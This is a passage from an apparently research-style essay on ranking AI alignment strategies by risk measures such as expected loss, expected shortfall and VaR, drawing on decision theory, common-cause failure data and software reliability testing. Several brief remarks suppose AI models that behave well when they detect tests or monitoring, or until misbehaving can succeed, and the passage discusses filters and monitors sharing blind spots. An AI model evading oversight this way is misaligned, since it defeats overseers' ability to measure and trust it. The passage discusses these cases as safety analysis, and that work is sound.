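*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that, in data from 1997 to 2015, both components failed in about 2% of the failure events affecting a redundant pair. The earlier estimate, based on data from 1991 to 2005, was 4%. These are shares of events, which differ slightly from beta factors. If 100 events consist of two joint failures and 98 single ones split evenly between the components, each component fails 51 times and about 4% of its failures are shared, which is close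 to the 5% in the calculation above.

The average covers large differences between components. Joint failures made up about 15% of the blockages that extreme conditions caused in the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Only five plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems, and those pumps had no joint failures between 2006 and 2020, so the estimate for them is almost the same as the industry-wide starting assumption.

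Where records are missing, engineers can score the design instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method in which they grade a system from A to E on eight factors, add up the points and divide by 51,000 to get the beta factor, which ranges from 0.1% for the best grades to 30% for the worst. The method makes judgements easier to compare, but the points were set using experience of similar equipment. Alignment researchers could grade safeguards for shared training data, base models and human judges, but they have no comparable experience from which to set the points.

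They can, however, test safeguards on the same cases and record the result of each one, even when another has already caught the problem. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks. Of 300 attacks that get past the filter, about 3 should also get past the monitor if the two fail independently, but about 18 should if 5% of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause. Testing the monitor on attacks known to defeat the filter is far more informative than testing it on attacks chosen at random. But the result applies only to attacks like those in the test, and it leaves out any shared cause that the test cannot trigger, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched.

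## Should the ranking be more cautious than expected loss?

Expected loss ranks A ahead of C, but ES at 99% ranks C ahead of A, although both use the same probabilities and losses. Anyone who prefers ES must therefore think bad outcomes deserve more weight than their size and probability already give them. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this extra weight is reasonable.

### The case for stopping at expected loss

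Expected-utility theory assigns every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their average utility. If the loss scale already measures how bad each outcome is, utility is the loss with its sign reversed, and the theory ranks strategies by expected loss. Its supporters think the loss scale should reflect how terrible extinction is. Someone who thinks 1,000,000 is too low a figure for the catastrophe can raise it, and a high enough figure puts C ahead of A on expected loss too.

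Their other argument rests on Independence, the principle that a possibility shared by both options should not affect their ranking. ES violates it, as Invariant Value Theory does. Suppose a developer has to choose between A and C now, but the project has only a 10% chance of going ahead. If the company cancels it, there is no loss.

| | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, C | 99% ES, A | 99% ES, C |
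|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project certain to go ahead | 1,100 | 2,000 | 100,090 | 20,000 |
| 10% chance of going ahead | 110 | 200 | 10,099 | 20,000 |

The possibility of cancellation changes which strategy has the lower ES, even though a cancelled project costs nothing under either. A has the lower ES before the company decides whether to proceed, but C has the lower ES once the project is approved. A developer who follows ES would first accept a sure cost of 9,000 to have A instead of C. After approval, the same developer would accept another 80,000 to switch back, ending up with C and 89,000 of unnecessary costs. Keeping A would avoid the second cost, but A would then have five times the ES of C.

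### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects Independence. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she objects that expected utility leaves no room for caring about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she will see either 100 or none, with equal probability. The second has the higher average, but choosing the first hardly seems irrational.

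Her choice might be explained by saying that the hundredth bird matters less to her than the first. The economist Maurice Allais found choices that no such adjustment can explain. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let winning nothing have utility 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires 0.11u₁ > 0.1u₅, but the second requires 0.11u₁ < 0.1u₅.

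A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: give up expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes, for instance by adding the regret of having passed up a sure million. Buchak gives up expected utility.

Her replacement, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one. Expected utility multiplies each step by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first puts that probability through a risk function r, which runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For a cautious person, r curves so that most probabilities come out smaller. With r(q) = q², strategy A scores

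−1,000,000 + 0.999² × 999,900 = about −2,100,

compared with about −1,100 under expected utility.

Risk-weighted utility has the same form as a distortion measure. If a loss L occurs with probability p and no loss occurs otherwise, the risk-weighted utility is −L + r(1 − p)L, so the catastrophe counts as if its probability were g(p) = 1 − r(1 − p). ES is the special case where r is zero up to the confidence level α and then rises in a straight line to 1. Pettigrew requires r to rise everywhere, which excludes ES except as a limiting case, but Mogensen (2024) requires only that r never fall, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Pettigrew uses the function r(q) = q^k, which gives the expected worst of k trials when k is a whole number. Buchak (2017) places her theory in the same family as Menahem Yaari's "dual theory", which also transforms probabilities according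 to how outcomes rank.

So Buchak offers a philosophical defence of measures like ES, but she also suggests a limit on reasonable caution. Mogensen reports that she thinks it reasonable to care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. That means r(0.5) should be at least about 1/6. For ES, the limit is a confidence level of about 40%. At 99%, r(0.5) is zero, so the better half of outcomes doesn't count. With r(q) = q^k, the limit is a k of about 2.6, but C does not overtake A until k is between 16 and 17, so by this standard a reasonably cautious person would still choose A.

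For alignment, the expected-utility side seems to have the stronger argument. Allais showed that people's choices violate expected utility theory, but that doesn't show that they should. Companies approve AI systems in stages, so a ranking that reverses once they approve a project is a practical problem.

### If extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew shows what extra caution can lead to when the scale includes an outcome worse than extinction. He addresses longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. For the sake of argument, he assumes that a future's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering, and he considers four possible futures. One unit of utility is one year of extremely happy human life.

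| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight with r(q) = q^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long futures last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. In the miserable one, a small oligarchy might have enslaved almost everyone. A donor can do nothing, give to a fund that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give to one that raises the probability of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes change in proportion to offset the difference.

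Preventing extinction makes both long futures slightly more likely. The happy one is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, so expected utility strongly favours prevention. With k at 1.5, the sign changes:

| Effect of preventing extinction | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the long happy future | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Through the middling future | +1.0 million | +1.5 million |
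| Through the long miserable future | −10.1 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

The rule now ranks hastening extinction above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction. A k of 1.5 is fairly moderate. At that value, the birdwatcher would take a certain 36 birds over an even chance of 100 or none, but would not take a certain 35. On these figures, the ranking reverses at a k of about 1.41.

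Most of the change comes from giving the long happy future less weight. Raising k from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the weight of the miserable future by 1.5, but it divides the weight of the happy one by more than 300. ES leaves out the best cases completely. At any confidence level above 0.001%, the happy future has no effect on ES, so even ES at 1% would favour hastening extinction.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but depends on how good the long happy future is. At k = 1.5, the result no longer holds if that future is more than about two and a half times as good as assumed. At k = 1.6, it holds even if that future is eight times as good. The result also depends on the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were one in a billion, the miserable future would contribute only −0.15 million to the total at k = 1.5. This loss is smaller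 than the gain from the middling future alone, so the case for hastening extinction would fail. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in a billion here.

Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a refutation of longtermists' values or of consequentialism, but takes no position on what to conclude. A risk measure that puts extra weight on the tail gives more weight to whichever outcome the loss scale ranks worst. If the scale treated lasting misery as no worse than extinction, preventing extinction would stochastically dominate the alternatives, and no monotone, law-invariant measure could rank it as riskier.

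The same thing can happen with alignment strategies. Let extinction be a loss of 1,000,000 and lasting misery a loss of 100,000,000. One strategy has a 2% chance of extinction. Another has a 0.9% chance of extinction and a 0.005% chance of misery. The second has the lower expected loss, 14,000 against 20,000. But its 99% ES is higher, 1,400,000 against 1,000,000, so an evaluator who uses ES would choose the first, which is more than twice as likely to end in extinction.

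### Replies to Pettigrew

So far the argument applies only to people who dislike risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone else with a story about eight roped climbers. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on and risk injuring them all. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that anyone whose choice could harm others should use a blend of those people's attitudes to risk, with extra weight on the cautious ones. Most people are cautious, so the blend probably is too.

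In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent explains the story better. The duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

They add that the blend may be impossible to define for future people, because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who is certain to have a fairly good life but will grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child she ends up having, because the cautious child's attitude favours having waited and the risk-loving child's favours having gone ahead.

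Mogensen raises a different problem, which concerns how to respect other people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people both have Allais's preferences. One policy gives the first person a sure $1 million and the second a 10% chance of $5 million. The other policy gives each of them the option they like less. A lottery can be arranged so that, whichever ticket wins, both policies pay out the same two amounts, but to different people. Total welfare is then the same under both policies, so a rule that applies caution to the total, as Pettigrew's does, ranks them equally, even though both people prefer the first. Respecting their attitudes seems to require calculating each person's risk-weighted welfare before combining the results.

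That method doesn't work for the long-run future, because a person who exists only in some outcomes has no welfare level in the others. Pettigrew replied that the chooser owes people a justification for the risk function, not for each choice made with it. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive. In the example, the totals are equal under every risk function, so appealing to a risk function gives neither person a reason to accept the policy they both like less. Mogensen's objection seems right, but it rules out only the argument based on other people's attitudes to risk. A cautious donor acting on their own attitude still faces the original problem.

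Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that if that donor wants to make lasting misery less likely, it is better to move probability from such misery to good or middling futures than to extinction, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. They mention working against permanent totalitarianism as one way to do this. The realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as preparing for a war between great powers, would probably make a miserable future more likely too. A developer who fears outcomes worse than extinction should likewise look for strategies that prevent those outcomes directly.

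They also find an oddity in the theory itself, which arises when two planets will either both become utopias, worth 100 each, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(q) = q², this gamble scores below zero, so ending both civilisations, which scores zero, ranks higher. Humanity can end its own civilisation now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it end the other one as well. Ending its own now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. The cautious rule thus ranks waiting lower, even though waiting might remove the other planet's gamble, which itself scores below zero. This happens because the chance of removing the gamble adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

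### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Others worry that expected loss is already too sensitive to unlikely disasters. If losses have no upper limit, a one in a trillion chance of a large enough loss outweighs any ordinary harm, so someone can change the ranking just by describing a larger disaster.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that this is hard to avoid. In their story, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks good. After 50,000 of them, the man has a chance of less than one in 10^21 of an immensely long life, and he dies soon afterwards. The same steps work for suffering, because a tenfold increase in its length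 seems to outweigh a 0.1% fall in its probability.

For losses, the story leaves three options:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain loss and any probability, however small, there is some larger loss that would be worse to risk at that probability.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the loss can make up for even a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** X can be worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, without X being worse than Z.

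If losses have no upper limit, expected loss is reckless, because a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe can outweigh any sure loss. Risk weighting doesn't fix this, since the same is true of a catastrophe given any positive weight. ES at 99% is even more reckless. To remove a one in a billion chance of losing 10^13, an evaluator using expected loss would accept a sure loss of up to 10,000, while one using ES would accept up to 1,000,000.

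The usual way to be timid is to put a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that this leads to extreme risk-taking near the limit. Suppose a year of suffering for 10^10 people is close to the limit. Then a coin toss that risks that suffering for 10^80 people could be better than one that risks it for 10^10, merely because the first gives one person two enjoyable days instead of one if the coin lands the other way. The objection is weaker against a limit set by facts, such as the number of people alive, than against one chosen to avoid recklessness.

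Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism, and argues that rejecting it is worse. Our discomfort with recklessness is weak evidence against it, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's more interesting argument is a dilemma. Restated for losses, it concerns someone who thinks a guaranteed loss v is at least as bad as a tiny chance ε of any loss, however large. If some guaranteed loss smaller than v is less bad than an ε chance of some enormous loss, multiplying both losses by a large enough number reverses the ranking. That violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, which is close to positive homogeneity. If there is no such smaller loss, even a trivial guaranteed loss is at least as bad as an ε chance of anything. There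 must then be two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that any loss at the higher probability, however small, is at least as bad as any loss at the lower one, however large.

Value at risk (VaR) can ignore a catastrophic loss if its probability is low enough. At the 99% level, a 1.001% chance of losing 1 has a VaR of 1, while a 0.999% chance of losing a trillion has a VaR of zero.

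Proposals to ignore probabilities below some cut-off can also miss rare catastrophes. If the cut-off applies to each outcome separately, the answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. With a cut-off of 0.05%, A's 0.1% chance of catastrophe counts if it is listed as one outcome, but is ignored if it is split into four causes of 0.025% each. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version that avoids this problem by ignoring a fixed share of the worst and best cases, except to break ties. With a share of 1% at each end, A scores 100, B scores 10 and C scores about 1,800, so B ranks first and C last, as under VaR at 99%.

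Bradley Monton defends ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, arguing that we live only once and may never see the average outcome that expected value describes. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, and their results average out. This reply holds for donations to many separate projects, but not for extinction, which no other decision can offset. Even so, that is a poor reason to ignore small chances of extinction.

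Developers can mostly leave this puzzle unsolved, because a choice between a 0.1% and a 0.4% chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on how to treat probabilities of one in 10^21. The puzzle matters when someone defends a strategy by citing a probability so small that no evidence could distinguish it from one a thousand times smaller.

### A case where the attitude changed the ranking

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares nine charitable projects under seven attitudes to risk. Some of the projects try to prevent existential catastrophes, including a "conservative" one and a "risky" one. The risky project does more good on average, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm if it has one. The table shows some of the results. Each score is the order of magnitude of the good or harm done per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000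 units of good and −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, wary of unknown odds | Making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, long-term, risky | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Existential risk, long-term, conservative | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
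| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Avoiding the worst" applies Buchak's theory to the state of the whole world. "Making a difference" applies a similar rule to the donor's own effect, so it penalises money that achieves nothing, and harm still more. The risky project comes first in the first two columns and last in the other two, where it is worse than giving nothing. Even mild caution about the donor's own effect rules out such projects. Saving 1,000 people with a 1% chance has the same expected value as saving 10 for certain, but a donor who needs at least a 3% chance before giving up the certain 10 would fund none of the existential-risk projects.

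Many of the model's inputs are guesses. It assumes that the long-term projects' effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they last 100 to 1,000 years instead, the risky project's expected-value score drops from 5 to 3, the same as the hen project's. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, so preventing extinction does well under "avoiding the worst". Pettigrew's model includes such futures and leads to the opposite recommendation.

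So advice to be cautious has to specify which bad outcome to avoid. A safety project that will probably achieve nothing but might prevent extinction looks good to someone who fears the worst state of the world, but bad to someone who fears wasting money. Rethink Priorities now plans to apply several decision theories alongside expected value, partly to find options that do well under all of them. Donors could also divide their money between organisations instead of giving everything to the most promising one. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to risk can be a good reason to do this.

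### Benefits that a cautious choice gives up

Caution about the effects of one's own actions tends to favour doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* makes this point about charity, where almost any project could backfire. A measure that counts only harm also favours doing nothing, because a system can't cause harm if nobody builds it.

Suppose again that deploying no system means a certain loss of 3,000 in forgone benefits. Only B then has a higher expected loss than not deploying. But not deploying has a lower ES at 99% than any of the three, since its ES is 3,000 and the lowest of theirs is C's 20,000. The forgone benefits would have to exceed 20,000, ten times C's expected loss, for deploying C to have the lower ES, and 100,090 for deploying A to.

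Uncertain benefits are harder to handle because the ranking by ES can depend on whether the evaluator records them as gains when they occur or as losses when they are missed. Leaving aside the 3,000, suppose C has a 0.5% chance of producing a medical discovery worth 10 million, in a case where nothing else goes wrong. If the evaluator records the discovery as a gain from deploying, C's 99% ES stays at 20,000, because the discovery falls outside the worst 1% of cases. Not deploying has an ES of zero and ranks as safer. If the evaluator instead records the missed discovery as a loss from not deploying, that option has an ES of 5 million, and C ranks as safer. The ranking can change because the shift in the zero point depends on whether the discovery happens; a fixed shift would leave the ranking unchanged. Expected loss favours C by 48,000 under either method.

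## How much evidence does each measure need?

The calculations for A and B took the probability of catastrophe as known. In practice someone has to estimate it, usually from a record that contains no catastrophes.

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that p is below 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

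To pass such a test reliably, a system needs a failure rate far below the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000.

The number of trials also depends on the risk measure. Suppose a new strategy has the same two possible losses as A, 100 and 1,000,000, but nobody knows its p. Strategy C fails so often that its figures are easy to establish. The table shows how many clean trials are needed to support each claim with 95% confidence.

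| Claim about the new strategy | Largest p allowed | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR is only 100 | 1% | 299 |
| Expected loss is below C's | 0.19% | 1,576 |
| 99% ES is below C's | 0.020% | about 15,000 |
| Variance is below C's | 0.0036% | about 83,000 |

VaR needs the least evidence because the claim is so weak that it would be true even of a strategy with a 1% chance of catastrophe. An evaluator who uses ES instead of expected loss needs almost ten times as many trials before preferring the new strategy to C.

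When two strategies risk the same catastrophe and have no other losses, the comparison depends only on which is more likely to cause it. Ruling out B's failure rate of 0.4% takes 748 trials without a failure, but even A has only a 47% chance of completing that many without one.

### Testing critical software

Aviation engineers have also run into this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

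AI developers can run more copies than that, and a million would cut the wait to about 14 months. But the calculation assumes that the failure probability is constant and that test conditions match real use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test breaks both assumptions, however many copies the developer runs.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception. A system that receives one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. The same approach might suit an AI system that makes a few momentous decisions a year, although somebody would also have to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it.

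Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from some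 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original it could be. Testers therefore need a long run without failures after every fix. This matters even more for an AI model, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original failure. Trials without failures before retraining are therefore weak evidence about the new model.

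Littlewood and Strigini do not think the aviation target is excessive. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They conclude that engineers cannot currently validate complex software to this standard, even by combining several kinds of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also says that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

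Some measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Developers can afford to run a few thousand trials on most AI systems. If those trials were representative, they could in principle distinguish A's failure rate from B's, but making them representative is difficult. Navaie points out that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when failure could be catastrophic for civilisation, so the evidence has to be indirect.

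### Sampling error as tails get fatter

When losses vary in size, an evaluator has to estimate more than a probability. The table shows each measure's typical error, as a share of its true value, when someone calculates it directly from 10,000 independent losses. The figures come from standard large-sample formulas.

| Distribution of losses | Variance | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with mean zero | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
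| Pareto, tail index 5 | 8.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | infinite | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Pareto, tail index 2.1 | infinite | 4.7% | 22% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | variance is infinite | 6.6% | infinite |

The error in a VaR estimate depends only on how densely losses cluster around one point. ES averages the whole tail, so the error in its estimate depends on how much losses vary within the tail, and one very large loss can dominate the estimate. The error in a variance estimate depends on the fourth power of losses. As tails get heavier, this error becomes infinite at a tail index of 4, well before variance itself does.

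More data still improve the estimate when the standard error is infinite, but very slowly. Halving the error takes four times as much data for thinner tails. For ES, it takes about eight times as much at a tail index of 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at 1.1.

Simulations give similar results. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) conclude in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. In *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, Dowd and Cotter (2007) find in simulations that the two measures are about equally precise when tails are moderate, but ES becomes much less precise as tails get heavy.

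Dowd and Cotter simulated 10,000 samples of each size, from 250 to 2,000 losses. With normal losses, VaR and ES estimates were about equally precise. With a fatter-tailed distribution, a Student t with five degrees of freedom, both became less precise, and ES lost somewhat more precision than VaR. They also found that estimates of 99% VaR from a few hundred losses were noticeably skewed, so the usual range of plus or minus two standard errors could be misleading.

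The comparison also depends on the confidence levels. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* compares VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5% and finds that VaR is estimated better than ES when tails are heavy. Simulating more cases may not help much, because simulated estimates of ES can converge extremely slowly for heavy-tailed losses, as Brunner, Piacenza and colleagues show in *Fat tails, expected shortfall and the Monte Carlo method*.

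An evaluator who wants a guarantee, rather than an estimate of the typical error, needs to know the largest possible loss. Pariente and Indelman derive a bound from samples that holds for any loss distribution with a known maximum. At the 99% level, with 95% confidence, the bound is no lower than that maximum until there are about 15,000 samples. After 60,000 trials with no loss, it would put ES at up to half the maximum. If the evaluator also knew that the only possible loss was an all-or-nothing catastrophe, the 3/n rule would put ES at no more than 0.5% of the maximum. Knowing what kinds of failure are possible can therefore lower the bound far more than extra trials can, but that knowledge has to come from outside the trials.

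### Extending the tail beyond the data

Extreme value theory is a way to estimate the chance of losses larger than any in the record. For most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow one family of curves. When the tail is fat, the curve is

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + y/(aβ))^(−a),

where a is the tail index and β sets the scale. An analyst chooses a threshold, fits a and β to the losses above it, and uses the fitted curve to estimate the chance of much larger ones. With a low threshold, ordinary losses that don't follow the curve distort the fit. With a high one, few losses are left to fit.

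Suppose 1% of losses exceed 1,000, and an analyst who has recorded 100 such losses estimates the tail index at 1.2. The standard error of the usual estimate is the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold, here 0.12. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. If the tail is a pure power law, the consequences are:

| Tail index | Loss exceeded once in 100,000 cases | Average loss beyond that level |
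|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 121,000 | 396,000 |
| 1.2 | 316,000 | 1.9 million |
| 0.96 | 1.33 million | infinite |

VaR varies by a factor of 11 across the interval, and ES ranges from 396,000 to infinity. Narrowing the interval takes a lot of data. Separating an index of 1.2 from one of 1.1 by two standard errors would require about 580 losses above the threshold, or 58,000 losses altogether.

According to a VoxEU column, ES usually gives no more information about the tail than VaR does. When the tail follows a power law, ES is a fixed multiple of VaR, so it adds only the information in the estimated tail index. However, the column also says that ES is harder for a bank to manipulate.

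The method assumes that whatever causes moderate losses also causes extreme ones. That is plausible for failures that grow by spreading, and researchers have begun to extrapolate similarly from tests on language models. It is much less plausible for a model that behaves well only until misbehaving can succeed, because its early record would contain no smaller versions of the catastrophe.

### When one loss changes the estimate

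Suppose the largest of 1,000 recorded losses is corrected upward by 1,000,000. The estimate of 99% VaR does not change, but the estimate of 99% ES, the average of the ten largest losses, rises by 100,000.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo proved that this sensitivity comes with subadditivity. Emmer and colleagues describe the result as a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, where an estimate is robust if adding a data point changes it little. There is a short proof for law-invariant coherent measures. Such a measure is never below the mean, and a single large enough loss can raise the mean of a record of any length as far as one likes, so the risk estimate has to rise with it.

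Emmer and colleagues doubt that this matters much in finance and insurance, where very large losses are real events rather than measurement errors. Insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. Emmer and colleagues prefer a definition of robustness that limits how far the probability moves on average. Variance, VaR, ES and expectiles are all robust by that definition.

For alignment, their reply seems right, because if a system with a clean record causes one catastrophe, its measured risk should change a lot. VaR can also be unstable. At the 99.6% level, increasing B's estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.401% raises its VaR from 10 to 1,000,000.

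The sensitivity of ES to large losses creates a practical problem when people have to judge how large those losses would be. If a review panel disagrees about whether one simulated incident would have ended in a loss of 1,000 or 1,000,000, the choice between those figures can determine the whole estimate.

### Scoring forecasts of risk

A weather forecaster who predicts the temperature every day can be scored at the end of each day. Lower scores are better, and a good scoring rule gives the lowest average score to a forecaster who reports the true value of the quantity being estimated. Squared error works for the mean. For VaR at 99%, a suitable rule adds 0.99 to the score for every unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.01 for every unit by which it falls short.

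Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such rule exists for ES on its own. An example with two possible states of the world shows why:

- **State 1:** a loss of 100,000 is certain, so 99% ES is 100,000.
- **State 2:** there is a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 and otherwise no loss, so 99% ES is again 100,000.

Under any good rule, a forecast of 100,000 would have the best average score in each state. If the two states are equally likely and the forecaster doesn't know which holds, any forecast's average score is halfway between its averages in the two states, so 100,000 would still score best. But that forecast would be wrong, because ES is now 145,000. A loss of 1,000,000 makes up 5% of the tail and a loss of 100,000 makes up the other 95%.

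Variance has the same defect. A guaranteed loss of 0 and a guaranteed loss of 10 both have zero variance, but a 50% chance of each has a variance of 25.

The problem disappears if the forecaster reports VaR and ES together. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, discuss what this means for checking forecasts. When ES is positive, one rule that works for a VaR forecast v, an ES forecast e and an actual loss y is

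[v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α)]/e + log e.

Rockafellar and Uryasev calculate ES by minimising the expression in square brackets. Its average is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest average is the true ES. This leaves ES/e + log e, which is lowest when e equals ES.

So the inability to score ES alone is a weaker objection than it first appears. Few coherent measures can be scored alone. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), expectiles are the only law-invariant coherent measures that can, and the mean is the only spectral measure that can. Emmer and colleagues suggest a simpler way to check ES, by testing VaR forecasts at four levels.

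Even a valid check of an ES forecast can take a long time to detect an error. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) study a method that works like a series of bets against the forecast. If the forecast is high enough, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows to 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%, so reaching that point is good evidence that the forecast is too low. They derive approximate lower bounds on the number of observations needed to detect the error when the VaR forecast is always right but the gap between VaR and ES is larger than forecast. Only losses above VaR can reveal this error, and at the 99% level they occur on average two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days.

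### An event that happens at most once

No scoring rule can do much to compare forecasts of a catastrophe that would end record-keeping. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 0.4%. Each year of survival favours the first by a factor of only 0.999/0.996, or about 1.003, so it would take about 1,000 years to favour the first by 20 to 1. Extinction would favour the second by 4 to 1, but nobody would be left to compare the scores. Scoring VaR forecasts helps even less, because a forecaster who always announced a VaR of zero would have a perfect score until the catastrophe.

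A forecast of a rare catastrophe can only be checked indirectly. An evaluator can ask the forecaster for probabilities of events that happen often enough to measure, such as near misses, failures of single safeguards or the results of planned tests, and see whether events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. The evaluator can also break the forecast into steps and test each one. Both methods can expose a bad forecaster, but a good record on small incidents doesn't show that the forecaster can judge the chance of extinction.

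Decisions cannot always wait for better evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the space shuttle *Challenger*'s launch. Those engineers lacked large statistical trials too. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements.

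### When the argument may be wrong

A developer might instead calculate the probability of catastrophe from a theory of how the system works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and S for a sound argument. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S).

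Suppose the risk calculated in a report is one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the report's argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01 to the risk, so the total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. In Ord and colleagues' example, the risk if the argument fails is 0.1%, and the total is about one in a million.

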